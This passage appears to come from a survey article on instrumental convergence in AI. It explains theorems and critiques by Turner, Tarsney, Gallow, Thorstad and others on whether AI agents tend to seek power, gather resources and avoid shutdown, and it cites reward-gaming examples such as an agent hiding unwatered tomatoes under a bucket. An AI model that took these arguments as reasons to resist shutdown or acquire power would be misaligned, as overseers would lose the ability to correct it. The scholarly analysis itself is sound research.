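At γ = 1/2, a reward of 8 that is three steps away counts as 1. An agent with γ close to 0 gives little weight to anything beyond the next state. At the entrance it compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the room itself, and with random rewards it is equally likely to choose either. As γ approaches 1, the end state dominates the total reward, and the chance that the agent enters the room approaches 3/4.

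Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and cannot change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

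Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that is off gets the same reward at every step, so the formula reduces to that reward, which averages 1/2. An agent in the room can go to the best of three places, and the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4. The room therefore has a power of 3/4 and the off state a power of 1/2, whatever the discount rate. But if we averaged only over reward functions that give 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state would have a power of 1 and the room a power of 0.

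### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one favoured distribution by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same list of numbers to the states in every possible order. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every list, at least as many arrangements support it as oppose it.

The toy case has six states: the entrance, the room, being off, A, B and C. Suppose the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run, and the reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. If the 1 is on A, B or C, the agent enters the room. If it is on being off, the agent presses the switch. If it is on the entrance or the room, the agent is indifferent, because it only passes through those states. The agent therefore prefers the room under three of these reward functions and the switch under one. Now suppose the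 reward function gives 0 to a single state and 1 to the rest. The agent prefers the room only when the 0 is on being off. In the other five cases it can average 1 either way, so it is indifferent.

"Most" can therefore mean as little as an even split, and every arrangement counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others, since designers usually try to write a good reward function.

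The main theorems all assume a finite Markov decision process and an agent that follows an optimal policy. In the table, one set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first.

| Further assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The futures open from one state contain a copy of those open from another, leaving out futures that are never uniquely best. Any discount rate. | For most distributions of bounded rewards, the first state has at least as much power. |
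| The futures that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, and the agent can reach the states involved only through these actions. Any discount rate. | Most reward functions favour the first action. |
| The agent maximises its long-run average reward. One set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes. | Most reward functions favour ending up in the first set. |
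| The agent maximises its long-run average reward and can reach at least two states where it could stay forever. | For any one of these states, most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere. |

The proofs rely on swapping rewards. Suppose the agent could also stand still in the room forever. Swapping the rewards for being off and for being in the room turns any reward function that favours the switch into one that favours the room, because standing in the room is now worth what being off was worth before. Different functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour the switch cannot outnumber those that favour the room.

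This match fails if the agent cannot stand still in the room, because the agent then reaches A one step later than it would have reached the off state, and with discounting the delay matters. Turner and colleagues describe such exact symmetries as hard to satisfy. Their results about long-run averages apply more widely, because a delay of a few steps doesn't change an average over an unlimited future.

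The theorem in the last row leads to their conclusion about shutdown. A robot that tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room may still cross it, but a robot that is off stays off, so if it tends not to end up off, it tends never to turn off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but dropping its usual score. When a ghost is just to the player's left, moving left ends the game, while other moves leave thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour not moving left, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

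Most reward functions do not always favour the action that leads to more power. Power is an average, so a few goals that do extremely well from a state can raise its power even if most goals do slightly better elsewhere. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They prove that the action leading to more power is also the one most reward functions favour when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other.

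Turner and colleagues also suggest, without proving it, that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, and they conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems do not model competition with other agents, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from others.

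### Turner's later work and his reservations

The symmetry argument also applies to agents that don't choose optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend it to any "retargetable" decision-maker, roughly one that can be directed at different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its utility function. They prove that every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. For example, an agent that always sought the end state it valued least would also enter the room three times in four, because when the four end states are valued at random, the worst is as likely as the best to be beyond the room.

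Turner has since come to doubt that the original theorems are useful for making AI systems safe. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that explains them, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects to how the post describes what rewards do, and thinks the 2022 paper treats rewards more realistically.

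His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the reasons. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a system for picking up litter strengthens its routines for recognising litter, looking for it and putting it away. Turner argues that a system trained this way will not come to value the reward signal above all, and that a reward function is therefore not best understood as a utility function. If he is right, a theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions does not establish what systems trained on those functions will want.

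This does not affect the mathematics or claims about an agent that really does maximise a utility function. Thorstad separately objects that the theorems do not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

### An agent that draws resources from several regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already modelled resources directly in 2016. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. More resources in a region can make more actions available there, and actions can use up or produce resources. A resource can be anything that widens the agent's choice of actions, including a technology. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It knows what every action will do, and it follows a plan with the highest total.

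The theorems concern regions that the agent does not care about. Suppose the sand counter cares only about the beach, but the island also has a wood. Without the wood it can count 100 batches of sand, and with fuel from the wood it can count 130. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from the wood. They assume that gathering the fuel never leaves the counter with fewer resources than it put in and does not tie up anything needed on the beach. If the fuel were useless for counting, they could prove only that at least one optimal plan gathers it, since doing so would not reduce the count.

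They also prove a version for an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the counter's scores for the wood's best and worst states differ by at most 20, the counter still takes fuel, because it gains 30 on the beach. If the scores could differ by 40, the theorem would not apply, and the counter might leave the wood alone.

These theorems show that the agent takes something from the region, but not that it takes everything. A more specific model, the Bit Universe, gives a stronger result. Each region is a row of bits, which can be 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it does not care about a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region except possibly one. If it does care, it burns the bits or sets them to 1, leaving at most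 one 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the region to one where people live. In either case, people who wanted some other pattern of 0s and 1s would not get it.

Much of this follows directly from the model's assumptions that extra resources never restrict the agent and that one region affects another only through the resources it supplies. The theorems apply to any utility function that meets their conditions, but the model gives no way to count how many do. The agent is also outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only with an added rule that certain events leave it with no effective actions.

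Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that a superintelligent system with no preferences about people would gain by stripping the Earth of resources, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The theorems do not establish this, because it depends on what the system would gain and lose in the real world. Someone who thinks people could make the attempt a net loss for the system can accept every theorem and still reject the prediction.

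### Tarsney's random agent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to assume less than Turner and colleagues, who assume that value accumulates step by step as discounted reward, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who assume particular rules about regions and resources. Tarsney uses decision trees, in which an agent follows branches from a starting point to a final outcome. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, and at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities. The tree must be finite and have at least three possible outcomes.

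Each plan the agent could follow gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every final outcome. The agent can also randomise between plans. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will keep doing so and that its utilities won't change. To choose between two positions in a tree, the agent therefore only needs to compare the lotteries available from each and take the position that offers the lottery with the highest expected utility.

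He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by a random utility function that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: exchanging the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability the same.
- Regularity: no range of possible utilities has zero probability.
- Non-uniformity: the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because an agent indifferent to everything would have no real goals.

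He does not assume that the utilities are independent or that every value is equally likely. An agent with such a utility function is a random agent, and it breaks ties at random.

Tarsney then defines three grades of instrumental convergence for a choice between two positions. A ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

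### Four definitions of power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and "wider" can mean several things.

| Definition | One position gives more power than another if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | the other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its range, so it extends them in every direction | Absolute |
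| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

The simplest case is when one set of options contains the other. Suppose an agent chooses between a menu of A and B and a menu of A, B and C, and that it is never indifferent between two dishes. If C is its favourite, which has probability 1/3, it takes the longer menu. Otherwise the menus are equally good and it picks one at random. It therefore takes the longer menu with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. In general, adding options can never make the best one worse, and regularity ensures that an extra option is best under some goals.

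The ties disappear when no outcome is certain or impossible and a resource lets the agent shift some probability from any outcome to any other. Suppose that three outcomes each have a probability of one third, and that money lets an agent move up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers one outcome to another does better with the money. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility is 0.5 without the money and 0.6 with it, so it would accept any risk of the worst outcome below one in six to get the money.

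Gallow, who has a rival model, warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Part of Tarsney's reply is that his results also show that agents may accept losses or risks to gain power. The results apply to some of the common means on Bostrom's list too. Free information never removes a lottery, because an agent can ignore what it learns. A dead agent has only one lottery, and Tarsney supposes that a living agent could get the same one by doing nothing. This idealisation fails for the shutdown seeker if idling does not count as being off.

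Inclusion and interiority rarely let us rank real choices, because most acts open some possibilities and close others. Relabelling outcomes allows more comparisons. In the toy case, the two positions have no lotteries in common, but swapping "off" with A turns the off state's only lottery into one of the room's. Tarsney's general theorem for permuted inclusion guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to enter the room as to press the switch. In this case, we can count directly and find that the probability of entering the room is three in four.

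The guarantee is no stronger, because the extra lotteries may help only agents that would have chosen that position anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. The first swaps the probabilities of X and Y, giving 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the second gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Although going down offers more options, every agent that prefers X to Y goes up and every agent that prefers Y to X goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

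Permuted interiority gives a stronger result because the extra options let the agent shift the chances toward any outcome. Suppose one position fixes the chances of X, Y and Z at 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Another starts at 20, 60 and 20 per cent and lets the agent move ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that wants only X takes the fixed position, so not every agent prefers the flexible one. But an agent that likes X and Y about equally and hates Z does prefer it, and agents of this kind make that preference the more common one overall.

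### Why power cannot rank every choice

All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can fill these gaps and remain even weakly convergent. This includes rankings by a numerical measure, such as the agent's average ability to bring about an event.

His proof uses two positions, which are easiest to compare when there are four outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

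| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, whichever it is, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A symmetric distribution can make nearly every agent easy to please or nearly every agent hard to please, and either kind of distribution can meet the regularity condition by giving all other utility functions a tiny probability. So a ranking that puts either elimination or boosting first fails for one of these distributions.

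Turner and colleagues' formula gives every state a number only after someone has chosen a distribution of rewards. Their method of counting arrangements does not settle this case either, because an agent with any rearrangement of the easy-to-please utilities does better by eliminating an outcome, while an agent with any rearrangement of the hard-to-please utilities does better by boosting one. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know more about its goals than that no outcome is special in advance.

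### When near-absolute power is within reach

An agent has absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals. The easily pleased and hard-to-please agents disagree about elimination and boosting, but absolute power has an expected utility of 1 for both. The easily pleased agent is indifferent between absolute power and elimination, so even absolute power isn't always strictly better than the alternatives.

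How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it already has. Suppose each agent can already boost one outcome, and that a failed attempt at absolute power brings its worst outcome, worth 0. The hard-to-please agent would try if the chance of failure were below 1/2, and the easily pleased agent only if it were below 1/6. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but expected utility changes gradually with the probabilities, so an agent values nearly absolute power almost as much.

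One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and peppers, but each would go along with anything another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict is more likely when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but Tarsney leaves the conditions under which it arises to future work.

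Tarsney also leaves open how the results apply to agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. A strong enough dislike would rule out absolute convergence. He thinks the weaker grades might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to be attracted to it.

Tarsney concludes that the predictive value of convergence depends on the opportunities that future AI agents will have. If superhuman systems have a good chance of nearly absolute power, most goals will make it tempting, unless the systems already expect to do very well without it or trying to get it would require great sacrifices. If they instead live among many others of comparable strength, as people do now, seeking power may be dangerous and may mean giving up things they want, such as a quiet life. Many of their choices will then be impossible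 to predict from any general ranking of power.

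## The view that common means tell us little about what agents will do

### Having something and trying to get it

Some philosophers think that knowing what would be useful to an agent is not enough to predict even what it has reason to pursue. Gallow, for example, would find a billion dollars useful but does not try to earn it. Whether a pursuit is rational depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails and what else the agent could do.

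Suppose the sand counter can either book the digger for its guaranteed five hours or try to build a bigger machine, with which it could count 12 batches. The bigger machine would be worth more than twice as much to it as the booking. But if the attempt has a 0.3 chance of success and failure would leave the counter with nothing, its expected utility is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, compared with 5 for booking, so the counter does better to book. It should try to build the machine only if the chance of success is above 5/12.

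Gallow thinks that talk of incentives hides an ambiguity. People who say that a superintelligent agent "will be incentivised" to acquire resources may mean that having them would benefit the agent or that pursuing them would be rational. The first claim is easier to show, but predicting what the agent will do requires the second.

Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring things would have only small downsides for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about its desires. This is only partly convincing. An agent that can design a machine in a minute loses less time for almost anything else it might want to do, and it fails less often. But greater ability also improves the alternatives to acquiring things, so a very clever sand counter would count faster with the digger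 it already has.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests the claim about rational pursuit directly. He starts with a finite list of possible worlds, each a complete history of everything that happens. He represents the desires of his agent, Sia, by giving each world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that better satisfy those desires. The list includes worlds in which she dies early, and she can prefer those.

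He first proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Some group of worlds must be more likely after one act than after the other, say with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. If Sia assigns a utility of 1 to every world in that group and 0 to the rest, the acts have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.4, so she prefers the first. She also prefers it with any other pair of utilities that gives the group the higher number, and swapping the two numbers reverses her preference. For example, if all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has reason not to stop and gather resources on the way.

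The instrumental convergence thesis concerns what is likely, so this does not refute it. To assess likelihood, Gallow draws the numbers at random under three main conditions. Every world has the same average number, values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it, and how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. An act is a convergent means, in his weak sense, if she has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* acts.

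When there are only two acts, neither passes this test. Any desires that favour the first act can be turned into desires that favour the second by reflecting the value of each world about the average, so that a world 3 above the average moves to 3 below. The reflected desires are exactly as probable as the originals, so Sia is equally likely to prefer either act, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering a plant.

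Most of his other results require descriptions of worlds detailed enough that no world could follow from two different acts. He calls such choices grand-world decisions. He wants this detail because an agent calculating digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to turn people into raw materials, and a model that recorded only the final number of digits would exclude that preference. For each act in a grand-world decision, some desires make it better than all the others. With n acts available, the probability that Sia chooses any given one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

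### Leaving less to chance and having more choices later

With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one act leads to a known world, and each of two others is a coin flip between two worlds of its own. The first act's value is a single random number, while the value of each of the others is the average of two, which tends to lie nearer the middle. The first act is therefore more likely than either of the others to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia has a 36.6% chance of choosing the first act and a 31.7% chance of choosing each of the others.

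Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the probabilities it gives to the possible worlds:

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

This figure is 1 for the act with a known result and about 0.71 for each coin flip. He proves that, for normally distributed desires in a grand-world decision, raising an act's figure while holding the others fixed makes Sia more likely to choose it. The bias is modest. Even if the other two acts spread their probability thinly over thousands of worlds, she would choose the predictable act only about half the time.

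Gallow finds another bias in decisions with several stages. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because only one of the five plans takes the first prize. This holds whether she is a resolute agent, which commits itself to the best complete plan at the start, or a sophisticated one, which chooses its first step by predicting what it will choose later. In general, he says, both kinds are biased towards choices that allow more choices later, though perhaps not equally strongly.

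A bias towards later choices can endanger an agent's survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, so playing allows more choices later but does not guarantee them. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, ten of the eleven possible plans begin with pulling the trigger. A resolute Sia who is equally likely to favour any of these plans will therefore probably play.

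The two biases can also oppose each other. Plans in which Sia keeps playing have less predictable results than taking the safe option, so the bias against chance counts against them. The same conflict arises for several of the means on Bostrom's list. Improving her own mind could give her many later choices, but it leaves more to chance because she cannot foresee what she would choose afterwards. If she is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may make the future less predictable than letting her die.

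For this reason Gallow finds a bias towards goal preservation, but not towards the other items on the list, survival, technology and resources, as such. Whether an act secures resources does not determine how widely it spreads probability or how many choices follow it. He is equally cautious about whether Sia would be biased towards eliminating humanity. People are unpredictable and a possible threat to her, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they responded, and a world without other decision-makers might leave her with fewer decisions to make.

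An agent can be biased toward an act and still be unlikely to do it. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but is very unlikely to pick either.

### Whether the model leaves out resources

Gallow posted an early version of his paper on a forum as *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*. One reader objected that the draft contained nothing resembling the acts on Bostrom's list. The reader argued that resources and technology matter because they put an agent in a better position later, and that a single choice between two acts has no later stage. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers that an agent can edit over a million steps, with technology that makes each later edit larger. For most random goals, the agent would then do better to get the technology early.

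Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision rather than one example. For a resolute agent, a decision with many stages reduces to a single choice among complete plans, and the agent is as likely to prefer one plan as any other. Plans that begin by acquiring power might be more numerous, but they might also leave more to chance, which would count against them. He wrote that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the reader's world.

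The reader correctly answered that the result about pairs of plans does not determine how likely a given first step is. In Gallow's own example, any two prizes are equally likely to be preferred, yet Sia probably waits on the first day. The reader also thought that the advantage of technology would remain if the result of every act were certain and the technology did not make more acts available, so that neither of Gallow's biases applied. That depends on how the random desires are drawn.

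Suppose Sia has ten moves to set a dial, which starts at 0 and runs from −100 to 100. Each move turns it one notch left or right or leaves it alone. On the first move only, she can instead fit a gear that makes every later turn ten notches. If she wants the dial to finish as near as possible to a favourite position, fitting the gear is better for 170 of the 201 possible favourites, worse for 18 and equally good for 13. But suppose she cares about the complete history of moves, and how much she likes one history is unrelated to how much she likes similar ones. The same number of histories start with each of the four possible first moves, so she fits the gear with probability 1/4, which is no bias by Gallow's test.

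The gear is useful because an agent that likes 70 will also like 69. Gallow's third condition excludes such connections between similar outcomes, and several readers found the condition unrealistic for that reason. He answered that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and invited critics to name a better one. The invitation is fair, but his model lacks a bias towards resources partly because of this condition, and not because of instrumental rationality alone.

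### How far agents would go for power

Thorstad argues that warnings about power-seeking AI need a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. He calls this stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The table compares it with the two claims he finds in Bostrom's definition and includes parallel claims about people and money.

| Claim | About agents and power | About people and money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help with a wide range of goals. | Money would help most people get what they want. |
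| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents would probably seek some power. | Most people seek some money. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. | Most people would rob a bank, or try to rule the world, if they could. |

The first two claims about money are true and the last is false. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals can decline a means that is very useful for one goal because it would harm the others.

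A common argument for the strong claim is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, which would seek power without these scruples. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is too broad, since a system that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about disempowering people, or that cares so much about something else that their disempowerment hardly matters to it.

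He accepts that training can produce flawed goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys. But he doubts that such simple errors will grow into catastrophic ones in systems that understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction better than the tomato-watering agent understood its task. It is weaker evidence about the model's motivation, because a system can describe what people want without being motivated by it, and its answer about an imaginary case may not match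 what it would do.

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that power, by which they mean being well placed to achieve one's goals, is compatible with benign goals such as saving the whales. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make a dangerous agent harder to stop, but it would not make an agent dangerous.

Thorstad raises another objection with a case he calls Dreamland. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter either of two rooms, each with a few states to move between, or shut down for good. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the rooms offer. The theorem used to show that most reward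 functions favour the rooms over shutdown then implies that most favour Dreamland at least as much as either room.

If defenders of the theorems accept this result as a prediction, telling the agents about Dreamland seems an easy way to remove the danger. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, they give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. Dreamland is doubtful as a safety measure, because it would run on a computer that somebody could switch off, and an agent that liked it there might want to guard the computer. Dreamland is much stronger as an objection to counting states, because how many states something counts as depends on which differences the agent cares about, and the theorems were supposed to hold without any assumptions about that.

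Thorstad's last objection concerns rearranged goals. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but he does not think he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them give the highest number to a crime. Yet adding crimes to the list does not make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent whose values favour shutdown acts on those values, not on their rearrangements, and it need not be lucky to have them if its training made them likely.

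Someone who uses the theorems to express complete ignorance can accept all this, since they never claimed that a particular agent would act on rearranged values. But they must stop treating the arrangements as equally likely once they know something about how developers trained the agent. Thorstad also expects a superintelligent agent that learns morality imperfectly to conclude that its own shutdown is better than the disempowerment of humanity. This assumes that the agent will care about what it has learned, which the orthogonality thesis does not guarantee.

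### What it takes to promote a goal

Almost everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument therefore depends on what "promote" means. He questions the premise that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.

On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be on some baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, the account gives the wrong answer when doing nothing is the best course. In Sharadin's example, a job applicant named Artie will get the job unless he follows up on his application. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, but it doesn't count as promoting his goal, because it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

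Comparing an act with not doing it fails when the agent has a good substitute. Suppose writing to either the head of department or the dean would get Artie the job, and he will write to one if he does not write to the other. Writing to the head then does not raise his chances, even though it guarantees that he gets the job.

The chance of success just before the act is also the wrong baseline. Artie later wants tenure, a permanent post. He has a 95% chance if he publishes regularly, 75% if sporadically and almost none if he never publishes. Because he will very probably publish regularly, his overall chance beforehand is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75%, so on this account it works against his goal, even though it gives him a far better chance than publishing nothing.

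Sharadin's remedy is to compare each act with a specified alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons then become comparative too, which can make an alarming claim harmless. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but this is worrying only if he has no other options.

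Sharadin applies the same test to resources. Almost any agent has a reason to seek extreme levels of resources rather than none, but this is dangerous only if agents often face that choice, and people could keep it from arising by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. A reason to seek extreme rather than moderate levels would be dangerous in many more situations, but many goals do not give an agent that reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

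Bostrom could reply that a million dollars might help if the shop had raised its prices, and that his paperclip maker always has some small doubt left to remove. But the gum buyer wants the gum now, and collecting the million would take time. Sharadin makes a similar point about open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi. Vast resources may be better for such a goal than moderate ones, but pursuing vast resources is harder and can fail in worse ways. Whether the pursuit is worthwhile depends on the odds, as it did for the sand counter and its bigger machine.

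The other account he considers says that an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the world the goal describes. Each grain Sia counts brings the world closer to one in which she has counted the whole beach. Acquiring a power station does not, unless her goal mentions power stations, so the premise about resources fails on this account. But on its own, the account rejects too much. Travelling to the beach does not add a grain to the count either, yet it is a means to counting. Sharadin notes that supporters of the account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, which brings back the question of what to compare the act with.

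Expected utility theory doesn't need a notion of promotion, because it always compares an act with the alternatives. This weakens Sharadin's claim that convergence arguments need an account of promotion, but leaves his main criticism intact. Anyone who restates Bostrom's premise in terms of expected utility still has to show that extreme acquisition is better than moderate acquisition for most goals, after accounting for the drawbacks and risks.

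### What Tarsney's results answer

Tarsney wrote partly in reply to Gallow and Thorstad. His results do not rely on Gallow's condition that desires for different outcomes are independent. His proofs about a position that offers everything another does and more also do not use his own condition that all outcomes are alike in advance, so they also hold for an agent that likes similar outcomes about equally, as Sia did with her dial.

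His point that agents may accept risks to gain power also gives some support to the inference that if power is useful to have, it is worth pursuing. It counters the objection that power is useful only when gaining it requires no sacrifice, but it does not show that the risks and sacrifices are in fact small enough to make pursuing power worthwhile.

Tarsney and Gallow differ on survival because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that a living agent can get the results of its death by doing nothing. This fails in Gallow's detailed worlds, because a world in which Sia lives and does nothing differs from one in which she dies, and she may care about the difference. No world can follow from both acts, so neither position ever includes the other's options. Tarsney can still compare them by relabelling outcomes, but his general theorem then gives only the weak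 grade of convergence.

Which description is better depends on what the agent wants. The tree planter cares only about rows of trees, so Tarsney's simpler outcomes include everything that matters to it. An agent that cared about every detail of how it achieved its goal would need Gallow's more detailed ones.

Dreamland is a problem for Tarsney's relabelling too, because a large enough network of sheep-counting states contains a relabelled copy of whatever the rooms offer. Thorstad's doubt about rearranged goals also remains, since Tarsney's random agent represents an observer's ignorance, not the result of training. Tarsney's conclusion about nearly absolute power bears on how far agents would go, but only for agents that have an opportunity to gain such power and whose goals nobody can predict. He says he aims to partly vindicate one premise of the argument for catastrophe. He is unsure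 how much weight the whole argument deserves, because it is unclear whether developers will find it hard to remove unwanted tendencies from AI agents.

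## The view that shared means should be adopted as final values

Nearly every agent may have a use for energy, knowledge and better tools, even if it doesn't seek them. In 2008 the blogger Roko Mijic proposed on this basis that everyone ought to value for its own sake whatever nearly all agents would want as a means. He called these things universal instrumental values. The sand counter, for example, wants more energy because it helps with counting, and on Mijic's proposal this becomes a basis for saying that people with no interest in sand ought to adopt energy as a final value.

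### Universal instrumental values

Mijic wanted to give precise form to transhumanism, whose supporters hope to use technology to extend human abilities. He thought his proposal was more objective than the usual moral lists, and contrasted it with one by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, truth and knowledge. Caligula could write a similar list with suffering in place of pleasure, and Mijic wanted a standard that would distinguish a set of values from its opposite. Usefulness seems to provide one, because most agents do better with more energy, whatever they think of pleasure and pain.

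The method is first to work out which things would help most agents, which depends on what goals are possible and how the world works, and then to adopt those things as final values. Omohundro's arguments about common drives support only the first step.

Environmental ethicists have debated a step like the second. Some believe that nature as a whole has intrinsic value because natural processes produce so many other things that have it. Elliot (2005), in *Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value*, notes the criticism that it is bizarre to base a thing's intrinsic value on its usefulness. Mijic's version is harder to defend because the environmental argument starts from products that have value, whereas energy is just as useful to an agent that wants only to torture people.

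Mijic did not want anyone to build a superintelligent system on his proposal. He thought using a new philosophical idea this way was far too dangerous, and preferred to give such a system the values people already have.

### Goal system zero

Richard Hollerith had been working on a similar idea for longer, under the name "goal system zero". It aims to make the process that carries out goals more secure and robust, and to give that process a better model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. The first aim would probably mean sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and building enough computers for vast calculations.

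These aims are close to the means on Bostrom's list, but Hollerith's proposal is a programme of work, while Mijic's is a way of choosing values. Hollerith's programme includes no use for the machinery once it is finished. A reader who favoured some neutral goal of this kind argued that ordinary human goals make poor final values. If people wanted happiness, the reader reasoned, they would all agree to have their brains kept permanently in a happy state, and clearly they would not. But this refusal suggests only that people want other things besides happiness, not that security and physics would satisfy them.

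### Land on the purposes of intelligence

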